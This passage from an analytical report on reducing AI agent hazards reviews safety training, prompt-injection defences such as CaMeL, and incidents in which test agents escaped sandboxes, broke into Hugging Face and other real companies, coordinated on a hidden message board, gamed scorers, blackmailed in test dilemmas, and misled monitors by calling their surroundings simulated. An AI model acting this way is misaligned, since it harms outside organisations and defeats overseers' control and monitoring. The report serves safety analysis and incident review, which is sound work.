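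The two results probably differ because they involve different kinds of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training text. Exploiting a software flaw also requires general programming skill, which a coding model learns from much of its training. Removing that skill would remove much of what programmers want from the model.

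Filtering looks even less promising against bad tendencies. In earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior, possibly because a model needs some knowledge of bad behavior to avoid it.

### Propensity: training out bad behavior

Developers mostly try to change a model's tendencies through further training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

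Kutasov and colleagues largely blame Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of it used conversations in which the model had no tools, so it taught the model little about how to behave as an agent.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. Its rate of bad behavior, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

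In the most efficient training set, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the AI gave careful answers in line with Anthropic's written principles. The AI faced no dilemma itself. This training set matched the best earlier result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Documents about those principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

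These results suggest that training can reduce this kind of hazard, but the study also shows why assessors should be cautious about concluding that training has removed it. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In unfamiliar situations, though, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. An assessor who saw only the blackmail scores would have thought that neither model still posed the hazard.

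Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas, but testers can include only situations they have thought of. Kutasov and colleagues cannot rule out other situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it.

Safety training can apply more narrowly than expected. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its training applied mainly to the character Anthropic had taught it to play.

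### Exposure: limiting what an agent can reach

A company that buys access to a model usually cannot filter its training data or change its character, but it can decide what the model may reach. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", looked for the combination of access that makes data theft possible. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions:

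- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written.
- It can send information out, for example by email or by opening a web address that contains the stolen text.

An agent that can read untrusted content, access private data and send information out can follow a planted instruction to collect the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the attack. Like David C of the NCSC, Willison distrusts filtering products, even those advertised as catching 95% of attacks.

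Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's condition, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to destroy data rather than steal it. The maintenance agent breaks the rule because it reads customers' bug reports, holds the database password and can run commands.

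If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision. An agent's access can also change during a task. For example, it could research a problem on the web and then lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes and recommends using other layers too.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google DeepMind, lets an agent keep all three properties but separates them from each other. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on the design, explains, it works in three steps:

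1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and when.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or a summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It tags each piece of data with its source and with who may read it, and checks the tags against security rules before using a tool.

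Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. An attacker has hidden in the notes an instruction to email them to a stranger. The second model might repeat the instruction in its summary, but the planning model never sees it, so the program contains no step that emails the stranger. Parameterized queries protect databases from SQL injection in a similar way.

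*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how CaMeL affects security and task completion in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, applying CaMeL to each agent cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

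Stronger models also benefited less from CaMeL. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, so it would be premature for a company using GPT-5.5 to conclude that CaMeL would reduce the number of tasks completed without improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large exercise in which attackers adapted their methods and had some success against every leading model tested.

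Every attack that got past CaMeL did so by moving from one agent to another. In one experiment, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for job applicants' details from a database, then told a third to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the details to an outside address.

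Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. After this change, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average. Each agent was secure when used alone, so an assessor who checked them one at a time would have missed the hazard.

### An email assistant with and without each condition

Willison and Meta both use an email assistant as an example. Suppose it summarizes new mail, searches its owner's mailbox for background and sends replies. It meets all three of Willison's conditions, so an attacker can email it a request to forward the owner's password-reset messages.

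The first version in the table keeps all three conditions and relies on layers. Each of the others removes one condition.

| Version | What it can do | What it gives up | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions, with filters | Read, search and reply without help | Very little | An attack that gets past the filter and the model can steal the mailbox |
| No untrusted content: it reads mail only from approved senders | Search the mailbox and reply to colleagues | Mail from new customers and other strangers | An attacker takes over an approved account, or a colleague forwards the attacker's text |
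| No private data: it cannot open the mailbox | Answer routine questions sent to a public address | Replies that depend on earlier correspondence | An attacker makes it send spam or false answers |
| No way to send data out: it only writes summaries and drafts | Read all mail, search the mailbox and prepare replies | Sending anything itself | A planted instruction distorts a summary, or data leaks by a route the designers overlooked |

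Suppose in the first version the filter catches 95% of malicious emails and the model ignores 90% of the rest. If the two fail independently, 1 attack in 200 succeeds (5% × 10%). An attacker who tries 200 different wordings has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Refusing mail from strangers would defeat the purpose for many people, because much of the mail they want help with comes from strangers. Cutting off access to private data works for a public inquiries address, but new messages in a personal inbox may themselves be private. Willison thinks the route for sending data out is usually the easiest condition to remove. If no route remains, even an attacker who fully controls the model cannot get the mailbox's contents, no matter how many emails they send. The designers can then rule out theft without knowing how often the filter fails.

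But designers can overlook a route. Claude's web tool could open only certain addresses, partly to prevent this kind of theft. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher got around the restriction with a website that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

A CaMeL version could keep all three conditions but would struggle with a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the steps would depend on the email, which the planning model is not allowed to see.

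#### Approval by a person

Meta suggests letting the assistant write either only to trusted recipients or to anyone once a person has checked the message. Limiting the recipients removes the direct route to an attacker if ordinary code enforces the list. Having a person check messages leaves that route open and adds a safeguard.

Human approval may be a weak safeguard. Willison describes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers each received one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. If owners of the email assistant refused the attacker's requests at the same rate, the attacker's chance of success over 200 attempts would fall only from 63% to about 58%.

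In its coding agent, Anthropic has replaced many of these requests with a better layer called "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action can go ahead without the user's approval. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. In a separate test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in this mode.

Even if those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, 720 trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1 in 240 attempts succeed. The evidence is weaker than that because the trials came from just 72 scenarios. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent testing and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

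### Agency: doing without an autonomous agent

Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would remove the agent altogether, because it would explain and predict but not pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes several ways to keep goals from emerging, including training the system on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world and restricting it to hypothetical questions. It could predict which emails need an urgent reply, but it would not decide to send the reply.

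Whether this removes the hazard depends on how people use the predictions. Suppose a company connected the system to a program that carried out whichever action the system rated most likely to raise profits. The combination would behave much like an agent, even though neither part had goals of its own. The company would also need to limit what the program could do.

Mitchell and colleagues take a more moderate position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risk to people rises as users hand over more control. They oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

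The maintenance agent could qualify as semi-autonomous if the company fixed in advance which commands it could run. It might also qualify if an employee had to approve each command, but the study of 1,053 developers suggests that such approval can provide little actual control.

### How the options compare with Kletz's methods

| Method | Counterpart for an AI agent | How a company can check it |
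|---|---|---|
| Minimize | Fewer permissions and less private data | Inspect the agent's permissions |
| Substitute | A model without the dangerous knowledge, a better-behaved model, or a predictor instead of an agent | Test the model's behavior |
| Moderate | CaMeL, which handles untrusted text only as data | Review the software that enforces the separation, and test the whole system |
| Simplify | Fewer tools, and fewer agents passing messages to each other | List the tools and connections |

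Minimizing and simplifying most resemble reducing a stock of chemicals, because a company can check them by inspection. Substitution can protect everyone who uses the model, including people who give it far too much access, but the tests used to show that it worked may miss something. This favors removing exposure first where the work allows it, and relying on changes to the model mainly for hazards that access limits cannot address, such as harmful advice to a user.

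As in chemical plants, removing a hazard in one place can move it elsewhere. Employees who find the restricted email assistant too limited may connect an unapproved one to the same mailbox.

### Whether customers would accept safer agents

AI companies can object that their product is capability. Even Willison says he gets enormous value from coding agents that run with as few restrictions as possible. OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people connect to their messaging accounts, received more than 114,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub in two months.

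OpenAI has made removing the hazard optional. In June 2026 it began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing requests through which ChatGPT could leak data. The company's security chief said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it makes the product less useful, and recommended it for people at higher risk. Willison praised the design but noted that its existence implies weaker protection in the default settings. OpenAI could therefore have removed more of this hazard for all users, but chose to keep the extra functions for most of them.

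A company that removes a capability may also lose some users to less careful suppliers. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test, compared with 81% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A criminal who wants the better hacking tool can use DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot's cuts by themselves do little to protect the public. Moonshot says it aims only to keep its open models from extending what the most capable AI can do in hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

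The objection is much weaker against limits on exposure. If a company stops its email assistant from sending data out, its customers' mail is safer whatever other suppliers do. The company also has a commercial reason to do this, since a theft would hurt its own customers. Removing hacking skill from a model mainly protects strangers, and only to the extent that attackers cannot get the same skill elsewhere.

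Removing the hazard can also reduce an agent's usefulness less than the objection implies. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test despite the cuts, so most programmers would probably not notice them. CaMeL reduces usefulness more, but a company doesn't have to use one design for all its work. Suppose an unrestricted agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and a CaMeL version completes 67. The company could give every task to the CaMeL version first and pass only the failures to an agent with wider access and closer supervision. It would then take the extra risk on 33 tasks instead of 100.

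Removing a dangerous capability from one supplier's models does little when other suppliers still offer it, so removal is better suited to a rule that covers every supplier. Such a rule would still come too late for models whose weights are already public.

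## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, chosen the test and set up the computers, so it could have added layers of safeguards or removed hazards beforehand. Restricting these agents would not have affected any customers, so the usual commercial objection to removing hazards did not apply.

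Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published in August 2026.

### The test

ExploitGym measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet connection. The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server that could download it for them. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

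Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous security work.

### How the incident unfolded

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and begin using the server as a message board. |
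| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the server. An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the server. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity overloads the server. Staff investigate and discover that someone has taken administrator control of it. |
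| July 5–6 | OpenAI rebuilds the server, blocks the known route to administrator access and withdraws a login that many agents shared. |
| July 7 | Testing resumes. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins that were already public and shares them. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, run commands on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories. |
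| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents. The same day, agents gain administrator control of one of its research clusters. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. |

The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI detected them eight days after the break-in began, through an alert about activity on its own network that was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

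### What happened to each safeguard

| Safeguard | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous security work | Switched off for testing | OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability. |
| Customer-version prompts and automatic review of risky actions | Left out of testing | OpenAI used simpler prompts for research models. |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not running | It covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. |
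| Separation between agents | Bypassed | Agents exchanged messages through the package server. |
| Sandbox | Bypassed | Two agents took control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. |
| Controls on outgoing connections | Worked, then bypassed | They blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, so it went through the package server. |
| Repairs of July 5–6 | Worked, then bypassed | Three early attempts to get out failed, but agents found another route by July 8. |
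| Staff observations in late May | Ignored | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. |
| Alert of June 27 | Not acted on | Staff investigated, but let the run continue. |
| Alert of July 5 | Worked in part | Staff repaired the server without dealing with the agents' communication. |
| Alert of July 19 | Worked, but late | OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours. |
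| Hugging Face's own defenses | Bypassed, then worked | Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. |

OpenAI had fewer independent layers than are listed here. The separation between agents, the block on internet access and the repairs all depended on the package server, so weaknesses in that server could defeat all three. Under layer of protection analysis, an assessor would not have counted them as three independent safeguards. The classifiers and the monitoring of reasoning did not depend on the server, but neither was running.

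The incident therefore suggests that a company can believe it has several layers of safeguards when most of them rely on one component. It is only weak evidence against defense in depth as engineers define it.

Two other safeguards failed because of people. In late May and again on June 27, staff had information that could have led to an earlier response, but OpenAI kept the agents running. OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but uses the milder "could have" in its technical report. It has not published the reasoning behind the June 27 advice. Staff may have trusted the remaining safeguards or seen the agents' behavior as an ordinary nuisance of testing.

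### The causes beneath the safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI used AI tools to search records of millions of training and test runs for the origins of the behavior, and found that training had rewarded some of the behavior.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the website had no function for this. The agent took control of the computer it was using and changed the time, which also earned a reward. Rewards like these make a model more likely to try similar methods again.

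OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model. The rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents learned to do this because it had trained them to work together through an approved tool.

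Unsolvable tasks were another cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

The three causes OpenAI gives for the incident were connected. Impossible tasks led persistent models to explore their surroundings, where they found messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. OpenAI calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it is hard to call the combination rare when much the same thing had happened at the company two months earlier. In May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left the first note.

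The incident had several root causes, as accident investigators use the term. It probably would not have happened if the package server had been unable to reach the internet, if the agents had received only solvable tasks, or if training had not rewarded probing. It might also not have happened if staff had passed on what they knew in June. Passing on that information would have been a safeguard, while the other changes would have reduced the agents' exposure or their tendency to break the rules.

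### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

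Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Most apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to learn about the scorer or reach its code, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. These figures come from an AI classification that the investigators had little time to check.

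OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained flags. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. A few withdrew for that reason, but most continued. OpenAI described one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None did, so a company that hoped agents would report each other's misconduct would have received no warning.

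#### Limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

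The investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate, all of which matter for choosing between layering safeguards and removing the hazard. The evidence on those points therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that the problem is fixable. But METR independently supports one part of OpenAI's account, that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

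### Whether more layers would have stopped the attack

OpenAI's strongest evidence for layered safeguards concerns protections it already had but did not use in these tests. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Because monitoring only observes agents, OpenAI could have used it without interfering with its measurement of their skill.

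This estimate is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But it describes the system OpenAI ran in August, after it had studied the incident and made its monitors better at detecting the same kinds of behavior. A monitor usually performs better on an incident its designers have already seen. An extra day would also have helped only if staff had used it. The tests continued after the June 27 alert, which came two weeks before the break-in.

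OpenAI also tested how the instructions and surrounding software in its products affect the models' tendency to attack computers outside their task. According to its technical report, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the version used in ChatGPT. With the version used in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it could fall to less than 1% of its level under the simpler research prompts. These figures are equivalent, so they may come from the same experiment. OpenAI calls the Codex results preliminary and writes that the tendency "can" drop this far, which may describe the best result rather than a typical one. It does not name the models it tested.

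If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. Seven could still have done serious damage, since one agent found the logins and shared them with the rest. But a small group would have had fewer agents to recruit and less work to build on, so the attack might never have started.

The automatic review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI replayed. METR did not test the classifiers that OpenAI had switched off, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions. OpenAI could not have switched them on unchanged, because the test required agents to attack software. It could have set them to block only attacks on targets outside the test, if the classifiers could tell those attacks from the ones the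 test required.

These results support layered safeguards, but they also show that the safeguards did not remove the hazard. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers with its protections on, and some of its agents joined the attack when OpenAI ran the model without those protections. Prompt instructions resemble workplace procedures, which rank low in the hierarchy of controls.

### Whether OpenAI could have removed the hazard

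Reducing exposure was the most practical option. The package server was the agents' main route to the internet and the place where they exchanged messages. OpenAI cut the sandboxes off from it on July 20 and later removed it from that research environment. For a test with a fixed set of tasks, the company might have avoided the connection by installing the necessary software in advance.

Removing access disrupted research that had come to depend on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports great cost and delays, with many research workloads still paused in mid-August. As at the chemical plant in Institute, the change would probably have been easier while engineers were designing the system.

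Leaving out the 198 unsolved tasks would have been cheaper and would have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat. But testers cannot easily tell an impossible task from a very hard one, and a stronger model's new abilities appear when it solves tasks that earlier models could not. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, so OpenAI could have expected many agents to get stuck.

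Changing the models' tendencies would have been hardest. OpenAI notes that users often want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it difficult to decide during training which ones to discourage. The company removed one hazard outright when it stopped all use and training of the research model on July 25 and restricted access to its weights. It could do this because only a few employees used the model. Withdrawing that model did not remove the tendency from OpenAI's other models. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, and a different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, had helped attack OpenAI's own network on July 19.

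#### The restart on July 7

OpenAI's decision to resume testing after the repairs fits part of the permission argument. The company knew that agents had taken over its server. It fixed the flaw they had used but left the models unchanged, so the hazard remained. OpenAI overestimated its repairs, and agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

The rest of the argument is harder to establish. The leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board, so poor communication may explain the restart better than excessive trust in safeguards. METR reports that OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, but there is no evidence that the repairs led it to launch more than it otherwise would have. OpenAI was also resuming a test, not approving a product for release.

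OpenAI tested the agents without classifiers partly because it expected the sandbox to contain them. Leaving out one safeguard because another is in place can be reasonable, as when a laboratory handles a dangerous chemical without its usual packaging inside a working fume cupboard. But it makes the remaining safeguard much more important, and OpenAI had not isolated the sandbox from the package server well enough to rely on it for containment.

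### Whether basic security was missing

The incident can also be read as mainly a failure of ordinary computer security. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, reports that many security experts recommend treating agents like employees who might turn against the company, by limiting their permissions and watching the network in real time. Kahn finds this more sensible in many ways than monitoring agents' reasoning, since companies do not read their employees' minds to catch insider threats.

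Much of OpenAI's account supports this reading, because it describes weaknesses that could have been found and fixed without a new theory of AI safety. Many agents shared one login to the package server. On July 19, agents took over a machine using a publicly known flaw in its operating system. Staff who learned of the message board did not tell the people who needed to know.

Better basic security might not have been enough to stop the agents. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package server. They then broke into Hugging Face, a separate company with its own defenses. Conventional security also assumes that attackers have limited time and attention, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents that could share whatever they found.

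Kahn also doubts that companies can rely on AI monitors, because Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt found that the AI analysis of the transcripts was often wrong or missed important details. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Greenblatt needed an accurate reconstruction of a complicated event, whereas a monitor only has to notice that an agent is attacking something it shouldn't. Kahn's other warning is more serious: future models may not reason in ordinary language, which would leave monitors with much less to read.

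Basic security uses both approaches in the argument over layers, since network monitoring is a safeguard and limiting permissions removes exposure. If experts are right that OpenAI neglected both measures, the incident is a reason to adopt both before relying on newer methods.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's technical report lists 34 numbered measures in its plan to prevent similar incidents. They fall roughly into four groups.

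| Kind of measure | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing access | 3 | Barring high-risk work from the internet; isolating or replacing shared services |
| Adding or strengthening safeguards | 18 | Stronger sandboxes, more monitoring, faster shutdown, clearer rules for reporting problems |
| Changing training | 10 | Penalizing unsafe behavior; teaching models to be honest about their actions |
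| Testing models' alignment | 3 | Checking internal models as well as released ones |

Safeguards outnumber changes to training by almost two to one. The count is only a rough guide to OpenAI's priorities, because one measure may take far more work than another and some overlap. A tool for stopping tests appears twice, and one training measure sets thresholds for when staff must intervene. OpenAI also told reporters that the safeguards it announced on August 18 were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra's hacking ability was another reason for them.

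One new rule addresses the mistake of June 27. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, staff could let a run continue without showing that it was safe. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically if nobody responds.

The training changes address the causes that OpenAI identified. OpenAI now rewards models for recognizing a broken task and stopping or asking for help, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions and stay within their original permissions. None of the 34 measures is specifically aimed at removing unsolvable tasks. OpenAI argues that it cannot guarantee every task is solvable, because there are so many and technical faults sometimes occur. If so, training models to stop when they are stuck is a better solution than trying to make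 every task solvable.

Models may learn to behave well only in situations like this one, as happened when Anthropic trained models on fictional dilemmas. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different and says it is prioritizing more general methods.

Marcus complains in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that developers address AI's problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought". Most of OpenAI's measures fit that description, since several extend protections it already used elsewhere. Its decision about future training is more precautionary. For two weeks, OpenAI paused one stage of training on the latest models it intended to release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind until it had tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models were aligned.

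## Other documented AI agent incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases and found that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that agents in its tests had targeted real people. Agents in commercial products have also deleted customers' data. These cases can be compared by the hazard involved, the safeguards in place, what failed, and whether the remedy added a safeguard or removed the hazard.

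### Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environments connected to the internet.

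- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the data, then came across a real company with almost the same name as its target. In four separate runs it attacked that company, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran it before PyPI removed it within an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from it to open the company's database.
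- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it recognized that the company was real.

Anthropic had left off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full skill, and no monitor could stop a run in progress. Apart from the models' safety training, preventing harm depended entirely on the environments being sealed. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense". Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

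At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to mistake the real systems for part of the exercise. The models had not needed to break out of anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

On September 9, Anthropic revised that explanation. Its researchers now blamed two tendencies in the models as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

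Researchers found evidence of biased reasoning by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model's written reasoning had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions. When researchers replayed key moments with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility more often but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned its planned upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

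The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run and also broke into an outside organization's machine. A working stop command might have prevented the break-in. When researchers replayed the research model's incident and offered that model a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

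#### How often newer models did the same

Anthropic then built simulated tests in which a model could succeed only by going outside the permitted targets or escaping its sandbox. In the first test, researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
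|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The figures in the middle column come from 150 runs and are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the AI system running the simulation tried to provoke bad behavior. The two newer models caused severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, training has removed less of the hazard than the models' scores suggest.

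Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that rewarding models for cheating during training contributed to the original attack.

#### Which safeguards would have worked

Researchers used records of the first three incidents to test safeguards that had not been in place at the time. The classifiers in Anthropic's products would have blocked all three. The company's auto mode for coding agents would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Auto mode had instructions not to interfere with legitimate hacking exercises, and the research model's run looked much like one.

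Another monitor, which reads records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers hid the written reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. Separate servers cannot prevent this kind of common-cause failure, because the same faulty argument undermined both the model's own restraint and the monitor meant to catch its lapses. The result also complicates OpenAI's plan to rely more on monitoring what models write.

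When researchers gave Mythos 5 a written reminder of which systems it could touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. A company that puts its safety rules at the start of a run lasting thousands of turns should not rely on them much.

#### What Anthropic changed

Most of the measures Anthropic announced in August added layers of safeguards. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company strengthened its riskiest sandboxes and extended monitoring to most internal use of agents. It also asked outside testers to state in every prompt what was off limits and to check that tasks were solvable.

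Other measures reduced the hazard. Security tests now run without internet access by default. Before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic had also begun repairing training tasks that rewarded cheating. During a month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments and reinstated them only after fixing them.

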